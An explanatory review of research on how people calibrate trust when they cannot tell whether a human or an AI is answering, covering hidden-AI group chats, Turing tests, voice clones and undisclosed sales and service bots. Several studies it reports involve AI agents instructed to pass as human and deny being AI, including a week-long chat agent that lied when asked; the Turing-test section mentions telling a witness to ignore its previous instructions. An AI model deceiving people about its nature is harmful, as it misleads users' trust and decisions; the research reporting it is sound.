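# How users calibrate trust when they cannot tell whether a human or an AI is answering

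## What it means for trust to match reliability

A customer asks in a shop's online support chat whether they can still return a laptop they bought five weeks ago. Within seconds, they get a reply under a first name, saying that they can return it within 60 days with the receipt. The reply may have been written by a chatbot, an employee, or an employee who pasted in a chatbot's draft, and the chat window looks the same in each case. The customer must decide whether to act on the answer or call the shop to check.

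Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a source and how often that source is right. Engineers first studied it in pilots and plant operators, who knew when they were dealing with a machine. Users of chats, phone lines, email and workplace systems often don't know whether a human or an AI is answering, and when they guess, they are often wrong. How well their trust matches the answers' reliability then depends on what they know about the possible sources and whether they find out which answers were correct.

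### Trust, reliance and reliability

Most of this research uses a framework from Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*, which drew together work on trust between people, inside organisations and toward machines. The paper describes two opposite kinds of failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and missed the benefits these could have brought.

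Trust is a user's willingness to depend on an answer or its source. Lee and See define it as something that precedes this willingness, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Under both definitions, trust comes before reliance, which is what the user does with the answer, such as posting the laptop back or changing an estimate. Trust and reliance can differ for practical reasons. For example, an operator may trust an automatic control but have no time to switch it on.

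Reliability is the share of a source's answers that are correct on a given kind of question. A support bot could be right about nearly every delivery date but wrong about half the exceptions to the refund policy. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for trust that reflects such differences between functions or changes over time, as when an employee takes over from a bot halfway through a chat.

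Trust is calibrated when it matches the reliability of the source. If a source is right 80% of the time, 80% confidence in its answers is calibrated; more is overtrust and less is distrust. Resolution is how much trust changes with differences in reliability. A customer who has 80% confidence in every answer from a service that is right 80% of the time has good calibration but no resolution, because they trust the bad answers as much as the good ones.

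Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured calibration and resolution separately. They showed 122 people answers and explanations from language models that are now several generations old, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. To assess calibration, they grouped the ratings into bands and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were correct. To assess resolution, they calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The participants scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities, which the participants did not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

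Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. However, the researchers had deliberately picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only about half of the multiple-choice ones right, and anyone who expected an ordinary mix of questions would look overconfident. The choice of questions less easily explains participants' poor resolution. In a further experiment, longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, although they did respond sensibly to plain statements such as "I am not sure". So a reader who has only the text of an answer may learn little from it about whether the answer is true, and will rely on what they know or assume about the source.

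### Who answered, who seems to have answered, and how well

Actual identity is whether a human, an AI or a combination produced the answer. Perceived identity is what the user believes produced it. Neither determines the answer's quality, and any of the three can change while the other two stay the same. For example, a shop can change the perceived identity by putting an employee's name on its chatbot's text, or change the quality by replacing the chatbot with a better one without telling anyone.

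An experiment that varies answer quality, warmth and the way the answerer is introduced all at once cannot show which of them affected trust. Suppose researchers assign half their participants to an employee, introduced as an employee, and half to a bot, introduced as a bot, and the employee gets higher trust ratings. The employee may have given better answers or written more warmly, or the introduction alone may have raised the ratings.

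Disclosure means telling users whether a human, an AI or both are answering. Researchers can isolate its effect on trust and reliance by giving everyone the same text and changing only the label. Any resulting difference is called a disclosure effect, but it doesn't show whether trust matches reliability. If trust drops by five points under the AI label, the drop may have corrected overtrust or deepened distrust, and an experiment with only one level of answer quality can't show which.

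To test whether trust matches reliability, researchers have to vary the share of correct answers under each label, "human" or "AI", and record it. The gap between trust and reliability then measures calibration, and the slope of trust against reliability measures resolution. To also test whether people respond to the way machines write, researchers need real answers from both humans and AI, each shown under both the true and the false label.

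### What learning the source should do to trust

How much should a customer trust an answer from an unknown source? Let p be the probability that a human is answering, r_H the reliability of the humans and r_A the reliability of the AI. Before the text itself gives any further clue,

expected reliability = p·r_H + (1 − p)·r_A

Suppose a shop's employees answer questions about returns correctly 70% of the time, its bot answers them correctly 90% of the time, and each is equally likely to answer a customer. The expected reliability is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8. A customer with 80% confidence in the answer has calibrated trust, even without knowing who wrote it.

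Suppose the shop now discloses the source of the answer. Confidence should rise from 0.8 to 0.9 if it was the bot and fall to 0.7 if it was an employee. The 0.2 gap equals the difference in their reliability, because nothing else about being a person or a machine should affect confidence that the answer is correct. If both were right 80% of the time, disclosure should not change that confidence.

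The size of the change in confidence also depends on what the customer believed beforehand. Someone already 90% sure of talking to a bot starts at 0.88, so hearing "this is an AI" should add only 0.02, while hearing "this is a person" should subtract 0.18. If the bot and the employee each answer half the chats, confidence after disclosure still averages 0.8 across all chats. Truthful disclosure should therefore leave average trust in accuracy unchanged if that trust was calibrated to begin with. It improves resolution, because users can now place more confidence in the more reliable source.

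Users who know how reliable humans and bots are can still trust an answer too much or too little if they are wrong about which one is likely to be answering. Suppose a shop's human agents are right 70% of the time, its bot is right 90% of the time, and the bot handles 90% of chats. A customer who knows both success rates but is 90% sure that a person is typing will have 72% confidence in answers that are right 88% of the time. If the agents and the bot were equally reliable, the customer's confidence would be accurate despite the mistake.

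People also trust or distrust a source for reasons other than accuracy. Lee and See divide the grounds of trust into performance, process and purpose, or roughly what the source has done, how it works and why it is there. Purpose covers motive, including a motive to lie. An employee on commission or a shop's sales bot may quote a correct price but not mention a cheaper model. Customers may also want to know who can authorise a refund, who will answer for a wrong promise, or whether anybody has understood their complaint. Whether a human or an AI is answering can therefore reasonably affect trust even when their answers are equally reliable. This is a problem for survey questions such as "how much do you trust this agent?", because respondents can include motive, accountability and care in what looks like a judgement of accuracy.

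In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with a human or an artificial partner of matched performance. When partners are equally reliable, trust in their accuracy should not differ, and on average it hardly did. Trusting behaviour toward artificial partners was 0.02 standard deviations lower and rated trust was 0.11 lower, neither of which was statistically significant. However, the evidence on ratings was too weak to rule out a small deficit, and results varied widely between studies.

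Other judgements differed more. Participants held artificial partners less responsible for outcomes than human ones, by about half a standard deviation, and rated them less competent by nearly as much. The competence gap looks like miscalibration because the partners' performance was matched, but it was no longer significant in studies where the partners also looked alike. The responsibility gap came mainly from online studies of imagined encounters, and the three laboratory studies with live interaction found no significant difference.

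### Learning from answers that someone checks

Customers seldom know a source's reliability in advance and have to work it out. Suppose a new support service is equally likely to be a good one, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right 50% of the time. The customer checks four answers and finds all four correct. A good service would manage that with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, and a poor one with probability 0.5⁴, or about 0.063. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the service is the good one is now

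0.656 / (0.656 + 0.063) ≈ 0.91

and confidence in the next answer should go up from 0.70 to 0.87. If the customer checks nothing, the probability stays at 0.5, after four answers or four hundred.

Mistakes count for more than successes here, because each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the good service by 1.8, while each error divides them by 5. After three right answers and one wrong, the probability that the service is the good one is only 0.54, little higher than at the start. A sharp loss of confidence after one error can therefore be reasonable.

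The customer's belief changes only with outcome feedback, which means learning afterwards whether an answer was correct. Experiments with unidentified advisors have tested how well people use this feedback, but it is unclear how much of it ordinary users get. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students, and 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. Those who trusted the chatbot more did not report checking less (the correlation was 0.01). However, these are self-reports, and a fact from a chatbot is easy to look up, but the customer with the laptop may not learn whether the answer was right until the shop accepts the parcel or sends it back. Even then, hidden identity makes the record of past answers harder to interpret, because four correct answers under one name may all have come from the bot, and an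 employee may write the fifth.

### Ratings, behaviour, and the words "aversion" and "appreciation"

Most studies measure trust by asking users for ratings, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Such a scale can show that trust rose or fell, but not whether 4 out of 5 is too much trust for a source that is right 80% of the time. Some studies instead ask users for the probability that an answer is correct, which researchers can compare directly with the share of answers that are correct.

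Reliance needs a record of what people do. Researchers count purchases, see which advisor people stake money on, or measure how far an answer changes after advice. For numerical estimates a common measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. Someone who first guesses 140, is advised 160 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

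Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this measure with 202 people who were guessing a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the actual weight. It was the average of earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm that had processed their guesses. The average weight on advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. Because the advice was identical, the difference cannot be explained by one advisor being more accurate. The researchers call this greater reliance on advice that seems to come from an algorithm "algorithm appreciation." The effect weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people who made forecasts for a living.

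"Algorithm aversion" is the reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than a human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast business students' performance from their application files. Some participants first saw how a statistical model performed on 15 students, some saw how their own forecasts performed, and others saw both or neither. Each participant then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. The model was the better choice throughout, yet people who had seen it perform, errors included, were less likely to choose it. This held even among those who had just seen it outperform them. Bayes' rule can justify losing confidence after an error, but these participants lost confidence in the model after smaller errors than those they tolerated in their own forecasts. A later experiment in the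 series showed the same pattern when the alternative was another person's forecasts.

The findings on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the aversion experiments, participants who had seen no results chose the model more often than the human. Participants became averse to the model after seeing it make mistakes, but later writers have often cited the work as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms.

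Pooled results suggest that people's preferences depend on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation? (2025)*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies, reports appreciation of 0.27 standard deviations when AI seems more capable than people and the task needs no personal tailoring, and aversion of 0.50 otherwise. MIT Sloan, summarising the work, gives sales forecasts as an example of the first case and explains that a group of coders, not the participants, rated how capable AI seemed in each setting. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from consumer research and found a slight average aversion of 0.21. They think this aversion is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. An average preference for or against AI does not show whether trust is calibrated, because calibrated trust would also produce a preference for the more reliable source.

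It also matters whether a study measured trust by ratings or by actions. In the forecasting experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen the model perform rated its forecasts and the human's about equally, but mostly bet their money on the human. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected published correlations between people's rated trust in automated systems and their use of them. The average was 0.15, which means differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in use. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a group of six people. The journal version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), reports that as automation became more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use.

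These correlations compare different people, who use rating scales differently, so a low correlation does not mean that a person's behaviour stays the same when their trust falls. Dietvorst and colleagues found that lower confidence in the model explained part of the shift in bets toward the human.

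## Conversations with partners whose identity is hidden

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told participants whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. Without reliable information about this, customer support users have to judge from the speed and wording of the replies and, on the phone, from the voice. If these cues revealed who was answering, users could adjust their trust without being told. Recent experiments suggest that text chats contain such cues, but people mostly miss or misread them.

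### Undisclosed AI in group chats

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well people read these cues by placing AI agents in live group chats. Each group consisted of three people, two people and one agent, or one person and two agents. The groups had ten minutes to rank salvaged items by usefulness after a plane crash in a winter forest, decide how a self-driving car should act when a death is unavoidable, or invent a film plot. Everyone had a neutral name such as Kevin or Bob. Participants expected to work with other participants online and had no warning that some might be AI.

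The researchers instructed the agents to write short, casual messages with occasional spelling mistakes, and to deny being an AI if anyone asked. About every 25 seconds an agent checked the chat and had a 50% chance of posting, which kept its timing irregular. Some supportive agents praised ideas and invited others to contribute, while other, contrarian agents challenged or dismissed their teammates' suggestions.

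After the chat, participants rated each teammate and judged whether it was a human or an AI, with "not sure" as a third option. The 786 participants, in 471 groups, made 1,572 judgments:

| | Called AI | Called human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 685 judgments of AI teammates | 217 | 358 | 110 |
| 887 judgments of human teammates | 245 | 495 | 147 |

Participants correctly identified 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI and wrongly identified 27.6% of the human teammates as AI. The first rate has to be compared with the second, because someone who called every teammate an AI would identify all the AIs correctly.

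Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two rates. It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every teammate leaves an impression of being more or less machine-like, and that a participant says "AI" when the impression passes some threshold. The impressions left by humans form one bell curve and those left by AIs form another. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′:

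d′ = z(share of AIs called AI) − z(share of humans called AI)

Here z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion below it. For this experiment,

d′ = z(0.317) − z(0.276) = −0.476 − (−0.595) ≈ 0.12

Yan and colleagues report a d′ of 0.117 after a small standard correction. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.007 to 0.257, includes 0, which is the d′ of someone who is guessing. A person who met equal numbers of humans and AIs and didn't lean toward either answer would be right about 52% of the time with a d′ of 0.12, and 84% of the time with a d′ of 2.

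Participants leaned toward answering "human". More suspicious participants would have identified more of the AIs, but suspicion alone would not have made them better at telling AIs from humans. With the same sensitivity (d′), identifying 60% of the AIs would have meant mistaking about 55% of the humans for AIs.

Guesses this poor should have little effect on trust. Teammates were AI in 47% of cases when participants guessed AI and in 42% when they guessed human. Suppose the customer with the laptop guesses equally badly, in a shop where the bot is right 90% of the time and employees 70%. Moving from "probably a person" to "probably a bot" should then raise their confidence in the answer by 0.05 × 0.2, or one percentage point.

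Participants were no better at telling humans from AIs in the groups of two people and one agent, where they judged both from the same kind of conversation. Their d′ was 0.02 for contrarian agents and −0.07 for supportive ones. Yan and colleagues also found no link between participants' knowledge of AI and their success at spotting it. This evidence is weaker, because each participant judged only two teammates on average, too few to measure individual skill.

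### Cues that software used and people missed

The conversations did contain information about which teammate was the AI. Yan and colleagues gave a statistical model a summary of how each teammate wrote and how quickly they replied. In groups with two people and one agent, the model identified the AI 95.3% of the time, compared with a third by guessing. It scored 0.983 on the 0.5-to-1 scale that Steyvers and colleagues used for resolution, and it did just as well without the reply times. Compared with the people, the agents used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", and had a more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone and a more conversational style.

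When participants explained why they thought a teammate was an AI, they cited speed, smooth phrasing and replies that seemed repetitive or scripted. They were more likely to label quick repliers as AI, but reply speed did not reliably indicate an AI in groups with one agent, and across all groups slower replies pointed to an AI. Customers of support chats make a similar mistake when they take an employee's fast reply for a bot's. Conversational language misled participants even more, because they treated it as a sign of a human when it was one of the strongest signs of an AI. The agents had instructions to chat casually, and apparently they did so more than their human teammates.

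The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants. The researchers fitted the model to chats in which they had already marked the AIs, then tested it on other groups with the same kinds of agent. The model was therefore built with a lot of outcome feedback, while participants had a single ten-minute chat and no feedback. They might have learned the same cues from a few hundred marked conversations, and the model might have done worse against agents with different instructions. Ordinary users also lack this feedback, since a company that hides its bot will not usually tell customers afterwards which chats the bot handled.

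### What trust followed instead

Participants also rated their trust in each teammate on a scale from 1 to 7. AI teammates averaged 5.22 and human teammates 5.47, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference between supportive AI teammates (5.57) and contrarian ones (4.87) was almost three times as large. Supportive AI teammates scored slightly above the human average, so the lower AI average came entirely from the contrarian ones.

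These participants evidently based their trust on how a teammate treated them, which is closest to what Lee and See call trust based on purpose. A person who welcomes ideas probably wants the group to succeed, but these agents were welcoming or not because of a line in their instructions, which gave them no extra knowledge of survival in the snow. Yan and colleagues did not compare trust with the quality of each teammate's suggestions, so it is unknown whether trust matched reliability. The contrarian agents deserved their lower ratings if they talked their groups out of good answers.

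Trust may also have influenced the guesses about identity. Pairs of teammates who received similar ratings for trust and humanness tended to receive the same verdict, "human" or "AI" (a correlation of 0.25), whereas similarity in how they wrote had no effect. Participants may have decided whether they liked a teammate and then called the likeable ones human, but the experiment measured everything after the chat, so it cannot establish the order. If so, customers would trust a friendly bot more and also be less likely to suspect that it is a bot.

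### When people know that one partner is an AI

Yan's participants had no particular reason to be suspicious while they chatted, whereas interrogators in a Turing test are trying to identify the machine. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used the original format, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanged text messages on a split screen with two "witnesses", a person and an AI, both trying to seem human. After five minutes the interrogator had to choose which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games among 126 psychology students and 158 people from an online panel.

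Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without this persona, when it was told little more than to convince the interrogator it was human, the figure fell to 36%. For another language model, LLaMa-3.1-405B, the figure was 56% with the persona and 38% without it. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games, so they were not choosing at random. In a later round with 15-minute conversations, interrogators chose the newer GPT-5, with the persona, 59% of the time.

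The 73% score is odd because it is further from chance than Yan's result and in the wrong direction. Interrogators who could not tell the witnesses apart would have chosen the AI as the human half the time. These interrogators saw a difference but took the AI for the human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the model fit people's idea of a human better than many humans do. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude. The human witnesses were not given a persona, and might have won more often with one.

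Because GPT-4.5 used a persona, the headline result may overstate how hard it is to detect an ordinary customer service bot. A shop's support bot is unlikely to pose as a shy teenager, and without the persona, interrogators identified the person in 64% of GPT-4.5's games.

In most other respects the test makes detection easier. Interrogators know that exactly one of the two witnesses is an AI, so they start from the correct odds and can compare the two directly. Detection is their only task, and they can ask whatever they like. Their most successful strategies were typing nonsense and telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but even so, few tried either, and most made small talk. A customer asking about a refund has only one conversation partner, a different goal, and no reason to type nonsense to someone who may be an employee.

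A warning that AI may be present can therefore make people look for better evidence, or make them more willing to say "AI" on the evidence they already have. The second effect doesn't help them tell humans from machines. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, ran online discussions among 221 students and included AI participants in some of the discussions. Afterwards, between 61% and 66% of students in every condition believed that an AI had taken part, including 61% in the discussions without one. These students were far more suspicious than Yan's participants, at least about the discussion as a whole, but their suspicion was hardly a better guide to whether an AI was present.

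Asking the question may have caused some of that suspicion. The answer sheet in Yan's experiment may have had the same effect, because it offered "AI" as an option for each teammate. Neither study shows how many people would have wondered unprompted whether they were dealing with an AI, which is what matters when a customer acts on a reply.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an article about the Turing test, Jones advises that people who meet strangers online should be "much less confident that they know they're talking to a human". This is sound general advice, because many users probably overestimate the chance that a human is answering. But it doesn't help them decide whether a particular stranger is human, and it has a drawback, since some people already doubt genuine human advisors.

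### A week with two chat partners

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied contact lasting longer than ten or fifteen minutes in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, part of their research on online fraud. They had 22 volunteers text two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, models well behind those of late 2026.

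In questionnaires at the end of the week, the volunteers reported more trust in the AI than in the human (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and was not statistically significant for reliableness (p = 0.076), the part of the questionnaire closest to trust in accuracy. As a measure of reliance, each partner also asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. However, the partners recommended different apps and gave different reasons, so the AI's app may simply have been more attractive.

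Some volunteers wondered about the AI partner during the week, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them dismissed their doubts. One asked the partner directly whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed the denial. When the researchers later revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one.

Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see warning signs as obvious once the outcome is known. That could explain why volunteers felt they had noticed the signs. It doesn't explain why they chose correctly, because the researchers had not yet told them which partner was the AI, and guessing would have produced about 11 right answers. The week of messages must have contained usable clues. Until then, nobody had asked the volunteers which partner was an AI, and they hadn't known that exactly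 one of the two was. A customer with a single, unexplained chat window gets neither the question nor that information.

The experiment was small, most volunteers came from a university community, and the human partners chatted as part of their job. Effort may explain much of the difference in trust. Volunteers sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages, and one described it as a very good listener. As with Yan's supportive agents, people trusted the partner that gave them the most attention. Their trust was misplaced in one important respect, because this partner was lying about what it was.

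### Voices and video calls

On the phone, users can also hear intonation, hesitation and breathing, but in short recordings these cues help only a little. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners identified AI-generated voices as AI-generated about 60% of the time. When they heard a clone alongside the real speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time.

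In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played single sentences to two groups of 50 listeners. Cloned voices could sound as real to them as recordings of people, but not more real, whereas some AI-generated faces look more real to people than actual faces do. Before the researchers mentioned AI, the listeners had also rated how trustworthy the voices sounded, and some of the artificial voices scored higher than the human ones. However, the researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, so the listeners lacked some of the cues that a caller would hear.

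Listeners may also trust those cues too much. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, a small experiment by Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), 22 listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, often with some confidence, but were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than chance. The human and artificial speakers read the same scripts, including every "um", so filler words could not distinguish them. The experiment used only two human speakers and two artificial voices, so the low score may reflect those four voices more than listeners' general ability. Brief practice may not help either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but made them no better at telling it from human speech.

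Spoken conversation is harder to imitate than a single sentence. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a Turing test on nine systems that listen and reply in speech. In 2,968 judgments of recorded dialogues, most of them under a minute long, listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time. They took real people for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems' replies made sense almost as reliably as people's, but their rhythm, stress and emotion gave them away, as did their habit of sounding like an assistant. Listeners who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time, and those who knew it least were right 64.2% of the time. In Jones and Bergen's text chats, familiarity made no consistent difference, so voices seem to offer cues that people can learn to use. However, the listeners were playing a detection game, and the researchers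 had collected their judgments by September 2025, more than a year before the current systems.

Video gives users still more cues. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026), 200 people had video calls with AI agents without knowing beforehand that they were AI. Afterwards, 80.5% reported that they had realised within ten seconds, and only 1% that they never had. They mentioned unnatural movement, facial expressions and tone of voice. Some also noticed the delay before replies, which averaged almost four seconds, compared with about a quarter of a second in face-to-face conversation between people. However, the survey question about how long they had taken to realise they were talking to an AI revealed that they had been, so some who reported realising within ten seconds may have realised only when they read it. Even so, the contrast with Yan's text chats is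 large.

People can recognise a machine and still be willing to talk to it. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, November 2026) compared 120 lines that actors had improvised as customer-service employees with the same lines spoken by six commercial speech systems. Listeners heard a customer's remark over a simulated phone line, followed by two versions of the reply. When the choice was between an actor and a system, listeners picked the system as the more human-sounding in 19% of trials. Other listeners, asked which agent they would rather talk to, picked the system in 36% of trials, and the most popular system was about even with the actors at 49%. In comparisons among the systems, listeners preferred faster speech, fewer pauses between clauses and livelier pitch. Both versions of a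 reply always had the same words, so these preferences did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

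## Sales calls and service chats from undisclosed bots

The listeners in these voice experiments had nothing at stake in the calls they heard. Companies want to know what real customers do when they learn that a machine is calling and, where the law doesn't require disclosure, whether telling them is profitable. Most experiments have found that disclosure reduces sales or trust. Few can show whether it makes customers' trust better calibrated.

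### A sales bot on the phone

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to six groups. One group got sales calls from proficient workers, another from inexperienced workers, and the other four from a voice chatbot. According to the publisher's press release, INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), one chatbot group never learned that the caller was a bot, while the other three learned at the start, after the conversation and after the purchase, respectively. The calls were highly structured, and the technology is long superseded. A student analysis of the data, Sisodiya's *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset* (2025), says the calls were short and offered a renewal that was open for 24 hours.

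The undisclosed bot sold as much as the company's proficient workers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut the bot's purchase rate by about 80%, to roughly the level of the inexperienced workers.

Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and ended the call sooner. They also thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Sisodiya reports that an analysis of the recordings found the undisclosed bot as knowledgeable and empathetic as the proficient workers. Luo and colleagues therefore attribute the lost sales to prejudice against machines. The loss was smaller among customers who had used AI before and when disclosure came later.

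Disclosure after the decision predictably did little harm, since the customer had already bought or declined. Customers told after the conversation but before the decision bought more than those told at the start, even though both groups knew the caller was a bot when they decided. Either the conversation had given the later group some reason to trust the bot, or much of the loss from early disclosure came from how people treat a bot while it is talking. The researchers report that hang-ups do not explain the result, but a customer who stays on the line and barely listens also learns less about the offer.

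### Lost sales and misplaced trust

Disclosing the bot caused the fall in purchases. The fall shows miscalibrated trust only if the bot served customers as well as a person would have and deserved the trust they placed in it before disclosure. The recordings support the claim of equal service, at least in call quality, but purchase rates can't establish whether the earlier trust was warranted.

Suppose 20 out of 100 customers buy from the undisclosed bot and 4 out of 100 from the disclosed one. If the offer would have suited all 20, disclosure made 16 people turn down something useful. If it would have suited only 4, disclosure kept 16 people from buying something they should have refused. The purchase rates are the same in both cases. If the offer would have suited more than 4 but fewer than 20, the effect of disclosure depends on which customers drop out. If disclosure puts off four in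 five buyers at random, it removes good and bad purchases in the same proportion, and customers are no better at telling a good offer from a bad one.

People also buy things for reasons that have little to do with trust. For example, cutting off a person in the middle of a sales pitch is much more awkward than cutting off a machine. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied phone calls urging borrowers to make overdue payments and found AI substantially less effective than human callers. They suggest this is partly because people feel less bound by a promise made to an AI. If sales calls work similarly, some of the lost purchases came from customers who no longer felt obliged to be polite, and who may have been better off not buying.

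The debt-collection calls also show that bots do not always match people, although they did in the sales experiment. Much of the repayment gap closed when human callers took over six days after the missed payment. A year later, however, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later ones.

The sales experiment has another limitation, which it shares with most research on chatbot disclosure. It compared a disclosed bot with an undisclosed one, but no group heard "you are talking to a person". If employees are the more reliable source, calibrated customers gain confidence on hearing that and lose it on hearing that a bot is calling. An experiment that discloses only bots records the losses and misses the gains, so even well-calibrated customers would look prejudiced. (Some services do the opposite and hide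 employees behind a bot's name.)

### High stakes and failed requests

People usually open a service chat because they need something, whereas a sales call interrupts them. In *Trust me, I'm a bot*, Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2022) asked 201 people to imagine moving house and having to transfer their electricity contract. Participants read screenshots of a chat in which an agent called Leon made the transfer without trouble. At the end, half of them learned that Leon was a chatbot. To raise the stakes for some participants, the researchers told them that a failed transfer would mean a much higher electricity rate.

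With low stakes, disclosure made no real difference to trust, which averaged 6.33 out of 7 without disclosure and 6.26 with it. With high stakes, trust was 6.56 without disclosure and 6.10 with it. A second low-stakes experiment with 197 other people included a version in which Leon could not make the transfer. Disclosure again had no effect when the transfer succeeded, but when it failed, trust was higher with disclosure (4.06) than without it (3.55).

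Mozafari and colleagues explain both results with attribution theory, which describes how people decide what caused an event. When things go well, people give the cause little thought and rely on what they already believe about those involved. A customer who believes that bots can't handle serious matters will therefore rate a bot lower on a serious request, even after it has handled the request. After a failure, people look harder for a cause. Learning that the agent was a chatbot gives them one, and the researchers think this works rather like an apology. Without that disclosure, the customer sees no reason for the failure.

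The components of the trust score fit this account fairly well. In the high-stakes chats, disclosure lowered ratings of Leon's competence by 0.58 points and of his benevolence, or concern for the customer, by 0.33. After a failure, competence ratings were the same with and without disclosure, at about 3.1, but integrity and benevolence ratings were each about 0.8 points higher with it. In Lee and See's terms, people thought better of Leon's process and purpose but not of his performance, so the gain in trust isn't evidence that they expected more correct answers from him.

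Evidence for the mechanism is thin. The researchers did not measure how hard people searched for a cause. They did ask who was responsible for the outcome, and participants blamed Leon more after a failure whether or not they knew he was a bot. The direct tests of whether the disclosure effect depended on the stakes (p = 0.085) or on failure (p = 0.104) were not statistically significant.

Still, the high-stakes result comes closer to showing miscalibration than the lost sales do. One questionnaire item asked whether Leon had the skills to deliver the service. He had just delivered it, so learning that he was a bot gave participants no reason to doubt his skills. The error was small, since trust stayed above 6 out of 7. The outcome of the request mattered far more than the label. Successful chats averaged 6.28 and failed ones 3.80, a difference about five times the size of either disclosure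 effect. Customers' trust mostly follows the result when they can see whether a request has succeeded, but the customer with the laptop can't see that yet.

### Users who already suspect a bot

Many participants who were not told that Leon was a chatbot seem to have guessed it. On a scale from 1 (chatbot) to 7 (human employee), this group's average rating of him was 3.02 in the first experiment and 2.68 in the second. Disclosure should therefore have changed their trust very little.

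van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal (2024), in *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots*, checked whether a disclosure changes what users think they are talking to. Their scripted bot handled a complaint about a pizza that had arrived late and cold and was not the one the customer had ordered, and it offered a full refund. It introduced itself either as "Sara" or as "Sara, a chatbot". The researchers first interviewed eight people in their mid-twenties, who tried the undisclosed version and then the disclosed one.

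Seven of the eight participants were fairly sure from the start that Sara was not human. They pointed to her quick replies, her perfect grammar and her habit of asking for information they had already given. Not all of them noticed the disclosure in the second chat. Those who did liked it, partly because they could stop writing polite, complete sentences. The disclosure did little to change their opinion of Sara, who had got them their money back.

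In the experiment that followed, 194 people each chatted with one version. Afterwards, only 24% of those greeted by "Sara, a chatbot" picked that greeting from a list, while 55% picked the one without the word "chatbot". Of the people who received no disclosure, 26.6% thought Sara was human, compared with 14% of those who received one. But the researchers found no significant effect of disclosure on what people thought Sara was (p = 0.072), or on how human or socially present she seemed.

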